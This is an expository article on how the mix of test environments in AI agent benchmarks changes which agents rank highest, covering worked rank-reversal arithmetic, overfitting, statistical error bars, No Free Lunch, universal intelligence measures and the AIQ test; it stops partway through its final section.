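# How the distribution of test environments shapes which agents look capable

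## What a test distribution is and how it enters a score

A benchmark for AI agents scores each agent in a number of test situations and averages the scores. People read the averages as a ranking of how capable the agents are. The benchmark's designers choose the situations, either one at a time or by writing a program that generates them, and their choice determines how often each kind comes up. A different mix gives different averages and sometimes a different ranking. Researchers have used proofs, artificially generated games and language model leaderboards to study how much rankings depend on the mix. The mix also matters when AI developers and governments judge whether a system could do serious harm, because they too rely on samples of tasks.

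Simple arithmetic is enough to make the order flip. Agent A solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. Agent B solves 70% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. If a share $w$ of the test consists of easy tasks, the expected scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w$$

$$\text{B: } 0.7w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.3w$$

and the leader changes at $w = 0.6$. With 80% easy tasks A leads by 74% to 64%. With 40% easy tasks B leads by 52% to 42%, although neither agent has gained or lost any ability. (If A were better on both kinds, it would lead at every $w$.)

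Equal weighting doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on how the tasks are divided into kinds. Suppose the benchmark's designers give both kinds the same weight, so that B leads by 55% to 50%. If they then split the easy tasks into two kinds and weight all three kinds equally, $w$ becomes 2/3 and A leads by 63% to 60%.

### The parts of a score

An environment is a single situation in which an agent acts and receives a score, such as a maze, a video game level, or a bug in a code base. People who work on language models usually call it a task. The agent is the system being tested. It may be a trained policy (a fixed rule that maps observations to actions), a learning algorithm, or a language model with its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, tracks its state, and turns its output into actions).

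The test distribution is the probability with which each environment appears in an evaluation. The environments may come from a generator, which is a program that makes them from random numbers. A benchmark of 200 hand-picked tasks also has a test distribution, with probability 1/200 on each task and zero on everything else. The target distribution is the range of situations the evaluators want to draw conclusions about, and how often each one occurs. It is usually broader than the test distribution, and usually nobody has written it down.

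In 2011 Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, turned this picture into a definition. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards.) A generalized environment is a pair $G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$: a set $\Theta$ of environments and a distribution $\mu$ over that set. One of their examples is a simulated helicopter that has to hover in place while the wind differs from trial to trial. An earlier paper from the group, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, has the more concrete phrase "parameterized problem generators" for much the same thing. In this notation an agent's expected score is

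$$S_\mu(A) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \mu(\theta)\, s(A, \theta),$$

where $s(A,\theta)$ is the average score of A in environment $\theta$. The agent's abilities are all in $s$, and the evaluator's choice of mix is all in $\mu$. A rank reversal occurs when A scores above B under one distribution and below it under another. An algorithm can thus come first merely because the weights suited it, a possibility that *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, also raises.

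The sum only makes sense if the scores share a scale. Whiteson and colleagues illustrate the trouble with temperatures. Taken as bare numbers, −32 °C and 130 °F average to 49, while −10 °C and 100 °F average to 45. Convert everything to Celsius and the averages become about 11 and 14, so the order flips. Rewards in simulated environments are just as arbitrary, since a programmer could have written −1000 per step in place of −1. Evaluators therefore use normalised scores, which put the raw scores on a common scale, usually running from 0 to 1. For Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, compute

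$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

and choose the two constants for each game so that nearly every score falls between 0 and 1. Other researchers anchor the scale to behaviour. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour, and they put 0 at the score of a random policy and 1 at the average score of whatever produced the recordings.

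Normalising also weights environments, intentionally or not. Dividing an environment's raw score by its range divides that environment's weight by the same amount. If $R_{\min}$ is 0, setting $R_{\max}$ to 20 when 10 would be enough halves what each raw point in that environment adds to the total.

Counting how often one agent outscores the other on the same environment removes the effect of score scales, and Whiteson and colleagues recommend it for collections of very different environments. The result still depends on the mix of environments. If each agent's success rate serves as its score, A wins every easy environment and B wins every hard one, so the agents tie at $w = 0.5$ instead of $w = 0.6$. At $w = 0.55$, A wins more environments but B has the higher average (56.5% against 54%).

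### Policies and learning algorithms

Testing a finished policy and testing the algorithm that produced it require different experiments. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a single trained agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat. A researcher can learn little about the subspecies from one rat's run. Testing a policy means freezing it and running it on environments from the test distribution. Testing an algorithm means training many policies with it, from different random starting points, and then deciding what to score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), on the standard suite of Atari games, contrasts scoring the policy at the end of training with scoring the whole learning curve. An algorithm that learns fast and then stalls looks better when the whole curve is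 scored than when only the final policy is.

The distribution can affect an algorithm's score twice, because the algorithm both learns from environments and is scored on them. For this reason, Cobbe and colleagues use two protocols. To measure speed of learning, they train and test on the full distribution of levels. To measure generalization, they train on a limited set, 500 levels by default, and test on the full distribution, so nearly all the test levels are held-out environments, which the agent has never encountered. A ranking of algorithms may therefore change when the training levels change, even if the test stays the same. Most language-model agents are already trained when they are evaluated, so the evaluator controls only the test, though their developers may have trained them on material that resembles it.

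### Comparing two rankings

A rank reversal concerns one pair of agents. To compare whole rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is the average of a score given to every pair of agents. A pair scores +1 if both rankings put the two agents in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking ties them (the convention that Omi and colleagues use). Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

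Suppose one test ranks four agents P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, S, R. Of the six pairs of agents, two are reversed (P and Q, R and S) and four are in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which is one third here and is often easier to picture than tau.

If the other test had given Q, R, S, P, three pairs would have flipped and tau would be 0, even though Q, R and S keep their order and only P has moved. Tau doesn't depend on margins, and a swap at the bottom lowers it as much as a swap at the top. Among ten agents, exchanging the best two leaves tau at 0.96, so a high tau can mislead someone who only wants to know which agent is best.

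### Fitting, overfitting and who knows the distribution

A practical worry about tuning motivated the 2011 framework. Whiteson and colleagues model an evaluation as an interaction between a designer, who builds an agent, and an evaluator, who tests it. They assume the designer cares only about getting the best score because they want methods that would work even in that case, though they don't think real designers are like that. For example, in Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, a designer could submit an agent that follows the known optimal policy from the first step, and it would beat every agent that actually learns.

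Whether such specialisation is a fault depends on the target distribution. In their terms, *fitting* is always desirable and means customising an algorithm to the target distribution at the expense of environments outside it. *Overfitting* is always undesirable, because it means customising the algorithm to the evaluation at the expense of the target. A helicopter controller that copes only with light winds is well fitted if it will only ever fly in light winds, but overfitted if it must also fly in stronger winds that the test happened to leave out. Nobody can show that an algorithm is overfitted without first saying what the target is, and benchmark papers often leave that implicit.

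Whiteson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of overfitting. In data overfitting, a learned policy or classifier matches one batch of data too closely. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself suits the test environment and does badly in others it was meant for. In uncertainty overfitting, the evaluators sample from a distribution $G$ that only approximates the target, and the agent suits $G$ where the two differ.

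Their open method makes $G$ public. Designers may tune on as many environments drawn from it as they like, and the evaluator then tests on fresh draws. This protects against data overfitting and environment overfitting, since tuning can't reveal which environments the evaluator will draw. It does not protect against uncertainty overfitting. Its advantage is that people can rerun the test years later and compare the results.

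In the secret method, designers see only a fixed set of tuning environments, and the evaluator tests agents on other draws from a hidden $G$. This protects against all three kinds of overfitting, and evaluators don't have to write $G$ down as long as they can produce sample environments. But the method requires a trusted third party and a $G$ that stays secret, so Whiteson and colleagues thought it was probably limited to one-off events such as competitions.

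ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar grid worlds without instructions. It has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page, the organisation behind the test does not accept scores on the public set as a valid measure of progress, because developers can tune systems to it. The US standards institute, NIST, has also started an ongoing programme that tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers never see (NIST, 2026).

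The meta-generalized method aims to provide the same protection without secrecy. The evaluator specifies a distribution over generalized environments to express uncertainty about the target. In each round of testing, the evaluator draws one generalized environment $G$ and tests the agent on a series of environments drawn from it. The evaluator cannot merge the two distributions into one, because the environments within a round share the same $G$ and the agent can learn about $G$ during the round. Whiteson and colleagues concede that the method could require a prohibitive number of trials.

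All three methods limit what a designer can exploit, but they do much less about a test mix that differs from the target mix. If 80% of the hidden test's tasks are easy and only 40% of the target's are, A wins by ten points on the test but B would win by ten on the target, even though nobody has tuned or leaked anything.

### A new sample or a new generator

Luck can also change a ranking. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". If each of $n$ answers is marked right or wrong and a share $p$ is right, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, works this out for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 points, and a gap between two models must reach 11 points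 to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem typically lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

At $w = 0.5$, agent B is better than agent A by 5 points. If both agents attempt the same 100 randomly drawn tasks, A will still come out ahead in roughly one draw in five, assuming that their successes are independent within each kind of task. With 1,000 tasks, that falls to about one in 200.

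However, the number of tasks can overstate the effective sample size. MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions, has 2,500 items, but these are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same problem can arise when a generator produces many variants of a few templates.

Sampling more tasks does not account for a change of generator. A million tasks at $w = 0.5$ would make B's lead practically certain, but A would still win at $w = 0.8$. An error bar covers only other draws from the same source. NIST's *New Report* page, which summarises the institute's guidance on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and two models can differ significantly on the former but not on the latter. Even the wider figure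 covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

The classic measurement of the gap between sources comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new images, and sampling error could explain only about one point of that. The order of the models hardly changed, so a new source can shift every score and leave the ranking nearly intact.

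Some changes of source are invisible from inside the benchmark. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, considers construction rules that drop part of the target. If a share $W$ of the questions is missing, then

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{excluded}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is one model's lead over another. With 30% missing and a lead of 4 points on the rest, the order reverses only if the trailing model leads by more than 9.3 points on the missing part. Reweighting the kept questions cannot settle whether it does, because none of them comes from the missing part. Li could check one case, a benchmark for predicting links between dictionary entries, by restoring the entries its construction had left out. One of 15 pairs of models changed order, and that reversal went away when Li reweighted the restored entries to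 resemble the kept ones in how many links they had.

When two tests give different results, it is useful to compare the effect of changing the source with the effect of a random change of the same size. Omi and colleagues have data for both. They drew random subsets from 57 datasets of recorded behaviour in control tasks, and an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in 24.7% of subsets of 10, 20.8% of subsets of 15 and 15.5% of subsets of 20. This still happened in about 10% of subsets of 25, even though those subsets contain almost half of the suite whose results they are meant to predict.

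They then grouped the datasets by what had produced the behaviour, such as human operators, scripted planners or trained policies. Rankings from different groups agreed poorly, with an average tau of 0.16 to 0.17, but tau was only about 0.26 even for random groups of the same sizes. Ignoring ties, this means about 42% of pairs reversed between groups with different sources, compared with about 37% between random groups. Most of the apparent effect of the source is therefore due to the small size of the groups.

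The same control showed a clearer difference in *BenchMarker* (2026), which studied flawed multiple-choice questions using ten language models and 12 benchmarks. Removing the questions with writing errors moved models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number of questions at random did.

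## What can be proved about rankings when the distribution changes

An average score is a weighted sum, so one agent's lead over another is a weighted sum too. Write $d(\theta) = s(A,\theta) - s(B,\theta)$ for A's lead over B in environment $\theta$. Then

$$S_\mu(A) - S_\mu(B) = \sum_{\theta} \mu(\theta)\, d(\theta).$$

If A does at least as well as B in every environment, A *dominates* B, and B can't overtake A under any distribution. If B does better in even one environment, B ranks ahead under a distribution that puts all its probability on that environment.

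Linearity also means that the order of two agents can switch at most once as an evaluator blends one distribution into another. Suppose A leads by $g$ under the first distribution and trails by $h$ under the second. A's lead falls in a straight line as the second distribution's share grows, and reaches zero when that share is $g/(g+h)$. In the example with easy and hard tasks, A leads by 20 points on easy tasks and trails by 30 on hard tasks, so the agents tie when 40% of the tasks are hard. If A leads on each of two benchmarks, it also leads on every weighted average of them.

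### How large a change a lead can survive

Most leads fall short of dominance, but a large lead still gives some protection. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, A leads by $g$, and a change in the test moves a share $\delta$ of the probability from some environments to others. Call the removed probability $r(\theta)$ and the added probability $a(\theta)$, each adding up to $\delta$. The new lead is

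$$g - \sum_\theta r(\theta)\, d(\theta) + \sum_\theta a(\theta)\, d(\theta) \;\ge\; g - \delta - \delta,$$

because $d$ never exceeds 1 and never falls below −1. A therefore stays ahead as long as $\delta < g/2$. The worst case occurs when the lost probability comes from environments where A scores 1 and B scores 0, and goes to environments where the scores are the other way round.

A lead of 0.06 is thus guaranteed only up to a 3% shift. On a benchmark of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, that lead is six tasks. Replacing three tasks that only A solves with three that only B solves makes the agents tie, and a fourth replacement puts B two tasks ahead.

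An evaluator who knows that the score difference $d$ always lies between $m$ and $M$ can guarantee the order for any shift $\delta < g/(M-m)$. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy, and A leads B by 0.2 on easy tasks but trails by 0.3 on hard ones. A's average lead is then 0.10. The general rule guarantees the order only for shifts below 5%, while this one guarantees it for shifts below 20%. That limit is exact here, because A's lead disappears when easy tasks fall to 60%.

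When a change alters the weight of every environment at once, a ratio is more useful. Let $G$ be the sum of $\mu(\theta)\,d(\theta)$ over the environments where A is better, and $L$ the corresponding sum of B's advantages, so that $g = G - L$. Suppose the change multiplies each environment's weight by some factor, and no factor is more than $r$ times any other. Then A stays ahead whenever $G/L > r$. When 80% of tasks are easy, $G$ is 0.16 and $L$ is 0.06, a ratio of 2.67. A therefore stays ahead if the weight of hard tasks relative to easy ones doubles, but B overtakes it if that relative weight triples.

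### No Free Lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms tie when every possible problem counts equally, so ranking them requires giving some problems more weight than others.

Their setting is a search for a good point in a finite set $X$. A problem is a function $f$ that assigns each point one of finitely many values. An algorithm looks at points one at a time, never the same one twice, and chooses each new point in the light of the values it has found. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any sequence of values $y_1, \dots, y_m$,

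$$\sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, a_1) = \sum_f P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid f, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over all possible functions. Any performance measure that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. A second theorem extends the result to problems that change during the search.

A small case with three points, each with value 0 or 1, shows why. There are eight possible functions. Whatever point an algorithm tries first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. If it finds a 0, four functions remain, and two of them have a 1 at whichever of the other points it tries next. So every algorithm finds a 1 within two tries on six of the eight functions. The values it has seen carry no information about the values it hasn't, so choosing the next point cleverly doesn't help. On average, a method that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding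 the maximum than one that descends.

The theorem requires only that the points be interchangeable, so the weights don't have to be exactly equal. For example, it holds if each point draws its value independently from the same distribution, or if the evaluator takes one list of values and averages over every way of assigning them to the points.

Structured distributions break this symmetry. Suppose the values in the three-point example never decrease from left to right, and the four remaining possibilities (000, 001, 011 and 111) are equally likely. An algorithm that starts on the right finds a 1 on its first try in three of the four cases, while one that starts on the left does so in one. Real problems usually have some structure, and Wolpert and Macready agree that no practitioner faces a uniform distribution. They add that structure helps only if the algorithm's designer knows and uses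 it. On their account, decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) have fitted algorithms to the kinds of instances that researchers care about.

Two algorithms with the same average performance can still perform very differently on individual problems. One may beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many. Wolpert and Macready count this as a real difference between them.

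Their theorems concern search, where an algorithm only looks at values. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents whose actions affect what happens next. His environments have finitely many states and never return to a state during the test, and all environments with the same number of states have equal weight. Changing the reward for a single action in a single state therefore gives another environment with the same weight. The agent can't notice the change before it reaches that state, which it does at most once. So whatever the agent does, every possible reward is equally common at each step across the environments, and all agents get the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

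### Weighting environments by simplicity

The best-known weighting of this kind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they proposed to include every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting for more. They write μ for a single environment. With θ in that role, so that μ can go on meaning a distribution, their measure is

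$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\theta \in E} 2^{-K(\theta)}\, V_\theta^\pi .$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. They may include chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.
- $V_\theta^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\theta$.
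- $K(\theta)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\theta$, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a fixed universal computer, the reference machine.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. The weights add up to no more than 1, so they work as a test distribution with some probability left over. Legg and Hutter point out that the standard No Free Lunch theorems don't apply, because this distribution is far from uniform. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula works as a definition but not as a practical test.

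Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would do superbly in one fairly complex environment but badly in nearly all others, so it would score very low. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, is at the other extreme. It uses the weights $2^{-K(\theta)}$ as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them as it goes, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It has the highest possible $\Upsilon$ by construction, but no computer could run it.

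The formula depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. But if machine U′ can simulate machine U with a $c$-bit program, switching from U to U′ lengthens any description by at most $c$ bits. For predicting a sequence of symbols, this means that changing the machine changes the bound on a predictor's total number of errors only by a constant.

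The guarantee for rankings is weaker, and Legg and Hutter say that a new reference machine can change agents' relative intelligence. If simulating the machines on each other takes $c$ bits in one direction and $c'$ in the other, the ratio of two environments' weights can change by a factor of at most $2^{c+c'}$. By the ratio rule, A is sure to stay ahead only if $G/L$ exceeds $2^{c+c'}$. Even a total of 20 bits, which is very little for two programs that each simulate a whole computer, gives a factor of about a million. In the example with easy and hard tasks, making descriptions of hard tasks two bits shorter relative to easy ones changes the mix from 80% easy to 50% easy, and B takes the lead.

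### Heaven and hell

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how severe this problem can be. They work with a slightly larger class of environments and discount future rewards, so that an agent's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1. They consider every *universal* weighting, meaning one that a computer can approximate from below and that gives each environment in the class positive weight. For a universal weighting $w$, the score of agent $\pi$ is $\Upsilon_w(\pi) = \sum_\theta w(\theta)\, V_\theta^\pi$.

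Their main tool is a simple lemma. If we multiply all the weights in a universal weighting by a small positive number $\varepsilon$ and then add $1-\varepsilon$ to the weight of any one environment, the result is another universal weighting, because every environment still has positive weight.

Corollary 14 states that for any version of AIXI and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal weighting under which that version scores at most $\varepsilon$ while the best possible score is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

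1. Let $w$ be the weighting that AIXI uses, and let $a_1$ be the first action it takes.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ in which the first action decides everything. Action $a_1$ leads to "hell", with reward 0 forever. Any other first action leads to "heaven", with reward 1 forever.
3. Build a new weighting $w'$ by multiplying all the weights in $w$ by $\varepsilon$ and adding $1-\varepsilon$ to the weight of $\nu$. By the lemma, $w'$ is universal.
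4. AIXI takes action $a_1$ and gets nothing in $\nu$. Its score is $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0 + \varepsilon\,\Upsilon_w(\text{AIXI})$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.
5. An agent $\pi$ with a different first action gets the full reward in $\nu$. Its score is $(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 1 + \varepsilon\,\Upsilon_w(\pi)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent that was best under $w$ scores at most 0.01, and an agent that does nothing sensible after its first action scores at least 0.99. The proof uses only AIXI's first action, so it works against any agent whose first action is fixed. The agent has no chance to show any ability, because the decisive action comes before it has learned anything about the environment. In a related example, Leike and Hutter give such an environment a weight of 0.999, and no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

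Corollary 13 keeps the measure fixed and changes AIXI's own beliefs. For any universal weighting $w$, there is a version of AIXI, with beliefs from another universal weighting, whose score under $w$ is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. The construction takes a terrible policy and gives AIXI a strong prior belief that its environment behaves normally as long as it follows this policy, but sends it to hell at the first deviation. While AIXI obeys, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so no evidence weakens the belief. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from obeying. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

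Corollary 15 uses the same device to favour an agent. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal weighting under which the policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

Dominance doesn't depend on how environments are weighted, but it can't separate good agents from bad ones in the class of all computable environments. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and a policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter's Theorem 18 shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, so Hutter's result doesn't set AIXI apart.

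To see why, suppose some policy $\sigma$ dominates $\pi$. There must be a shortest sequence of events after which the two choose different actions while rewards still count. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for $\pi$ that replays these events, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s next action and 0 forever otherwise. In that environment $\pi$ gets more reward than $\sigma$, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ dominates $\pi$. The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because it only needs to store a finite list of events and one action. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments.

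Together with the lemma on weightings, this implies that if two agents ever diverge in this way, either can be ranked above the other by choosing a suitable universal weighting. An evaluator can do this by putting nearly all the weight on the buddy environment of the agent they want to rank higher.

### Does a natural reference machine help?

One objection is that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their worst examples are unnatural. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, measured, for instance, by its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They also wrote that the order of the simple agents in their examples was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

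Those examples are an easy test, though. The first agent acts at random, the second learns which action yields the most reward after each observation, the third also remembers one step further back, and the fourth also plans one step further ahead. Each can exploit more or less every regularity that its predecessor can, which comes close to dominance, and under dominance the weights hardly matter. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complex agents it is usually difficult to establish which scores higher. The order depends on the machine when agents have different strengths.

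Hibbard proved that some constraint on the machine is necessary. He starts from an ordinary universal machine and picks any environment. His new machine runs this environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", and runs an ordinary program only if $n+1$ zeros precede it. The new machine is still universal, since it can run anything the old one could. The favoured environment has weight 1/2, and all the others together have less than $2^{-n}$. With $n = 10$, an agent's score is half its value in the favoured environment plus less than 0.001.

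One way to make "natural" precise is to require that the new machine and some ordinary machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter list upper bounds on the lengths of these programs for two of their constructions, the dogmatic prior and an *indifference prior* for agents that care only about the first $m$ steps. The indifference prior's machine uses the first $m$ bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions, so that all agents tie, much as they do under No Free Lunch.

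| Construction | Extra bits to run the rigged machine on the ordinary one | Extra bits to run the ordinary machine on the rigged one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | $K(U) + K(m)$ + a constant | $m$ |
| Dogmatic prior | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ + a constant | $-\log_2 \varepsilon$, rounded up |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program with which the ordinary machine can simulate itself, and $K(\pi)$ is the length of the shortest program for the favoured policy. Limiting these overheads rules out the indifference prior for long-lived agents, but it restricts the dogmatic prior much less. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the rigged machine needs only 10 extra bits to run any ordinary program, and $K(\pi)$ is also small for a policy such as "do nothing".

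The heaven and hell construction needs even fewer extra bits. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/2$ gives a machine that runs the trap when a program starts with 0 and otherwise drops the first bit and runs the rest as usual, so it can simulate the ordinary machine with one extra bit. AIXI scores below 1/2 on it, and every agent with a different first action scores above 1/2. To exclude this machine, a limit on the extra bits needed for simulation would have to be below one bit, or the ordinary machine would have to need too many bits to simulate this one, although the trap takes only a few lines to describe. The limit also has to be measured from an ordinary machine, so, as Leike and Hutter observe, it only shifts the choice to that machine.

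In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a starting point. His motivating example is a machine that outputs a particular string of a million random bits when it receives the program "0", and behaves normally when a program starts with 1. This gives the string a probability above 1/2, where a normal machine would give it about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The odd machine can simulate the normal one with one extra bit, but the normal one needs about a million bits to simulate the odd one. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate in general.

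He turned the idea into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one. If that machine is also universal, the walk moves to it and the process repeats. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, these could serve as weights for the machines, and unnatural machines would have low weights because the walk would seldom reach them.

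Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. He built an endless chain of universal machines in which the $i$-th leads to the next with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. A walk that starts on this chain has at least a 29% chance of staying on it forever, never returning to its starting point. Stable frequencies do exist for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set. Renaming the outputs of every machine in a suitable set produces an equally suitable set, and Müller argues from this that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail too. This argument is broader than his theorem, which covers only his own random walk. Researchers still fix an arbitrary universal machine, as *Law without law* (2017) does in its definitions.

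*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without assigning numerical weights to environments. For any two agents, each deterministic environment votes for the one that earns more reward in it. An *ultrafilter*, a device from mathematical logic, specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win the vote. This produces a consistent order of all deterministic agents, and with infinitely many voters it can avoid Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about elections.

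Choosing an ultrafilter plays the same role as choosing weights, and Alexander stresses that A's victory under one ultrafilter generally has no bearing on the result under another. An ultrafilter also gives all the influence to one side of any two-way division of the environments. If they are divided by whether the first observation is an even or an odd number, for example, one of the two groups decides every election. Under some ultrafilters, a single environment decides every election. Others exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can give a concrete example of one, so an evaluator could never use them.

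Hibbard's more practical remedy is to write environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set minimum and maximum program lengths. The minimum keeps a few very short programs from dominating the score, and the numerical operations make the environments more like the physical world. People still have to choose the language, as they do in the AIQ test, which samples random programs, but anyone can inspect the language and try another.

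### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems all prove that a distribution with some property exists, but not that an evaluator is likely to pick it. In the earlier benchmark of 100 tasks, where A leads by six, suppose that A alone solves 18 tasks, B alone solves 12, and the agents do equally well on the other 70. Replacing three tasks that only A solves with three that only B solves produces a tie, and no other three replacements do. If the evaluator instead removes three tasks at random and draws three new ones from a source with the same proportions, the chance of a tie is about one in 115,000.

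The environment in Corollary 14 is a trap for one particular agent, and building it requires knowing that agent's first action. An evaluator who fixes the test before seeing the agents can't target one of them as precisely. If there are two possible actions and the test gives equal weight to a trap and its mirror image, in which heaven and hell are swapped, the two environments together add the same amount to every agent's score and don't change the ranking.

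Restricting the environments can rule out the bad results, which restricting the machine could not do. Those results depend on mistakes that an agent can never undo or never discover. Leike and Hutter note that an agent with poor initial beliefs still ends up acting almost optimally if the environment is fully observable, every state remains reachable, and the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Its score on a short test can still depend heavily on those initial beliefs.

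Real changes to a test are neither adversarial nor purely random. Replacing every image in the ImageNet test set barely changed the order of the models, even though changing 3% of a test could be enough to undo a lead of 0.06. But Omi and colleagues found that rankings often changed from one random group of datasets to another. The theorems are compatible with both findings because they do not specify how strongly success in one environment is correlated with success in another.

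## Tests that sample environments as random programs

Only experiments can show how often changes in the mix of environments change the ranking of real agents. Legg and Hutter's universal measure is a natural starting point because it assigns a weight to every computable environment, but it cannot be computed. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a test that approximates it, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test runs learning algorithms in environments that are programs made of random symbols.

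### From random symbols to a score

The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions. A BF program works on a row of memory cells that hold small whole numbers. Two instructions move a pointer along the row, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, one reads from the input and one writes to the output. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which puts a random number in the current cell, so that environments can involve chance.

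The test works as follows.

1. Draw random symbols until the one that marks the end of a program comes up. One more random bit decides whether the environment reverses the sign of its rewards.
2. Delete pointless code, such as a step right followed by a step left. Discard the program if it lacks a read instruction or a write instruction.
3. Discard it as well if it ever needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action.
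4. Let the agent interact with the program for a fixed number of rounds. In each round the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions. The first number it writes is the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the second is the agent's next observation.
5. Record the average reward, and repeat with new programs.

By default the cells hold five different symbols, which gives the agent five possible actions. Its estimated AIQ after $N$ programs is

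$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is what agent $\pi$ earned in the environment that program $p_i$ computes.

The weight $2^{-K}$ from Legg and Hutter's formula does not appear because the sampling already applies it. Random bits produce any particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Multiplying the scores by $2^{-\ell}$ as well would apply the weight twice.

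Sampling weights environments slightly differently from Legg and Hutter, who count only the shortest program for each environment. Sampling counts every program that produces the environment, so nobody has to search for the shortest one. The C-test, an older test in which agents predict sequences of symbols, required that search, and establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running over 2 trillion others.

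### What the discards change

The rule about reading and writing mostly removes short programs. If all ten symbols (nine instructions and the end marker) are equally likely, it keeps about 2.5% of programs with two instructions and 82% of those with twenty. About two thirds of programs would have ten symbols or fewer before filtering, but just under 40% of the programs that Legg and Veness accepted were that short.

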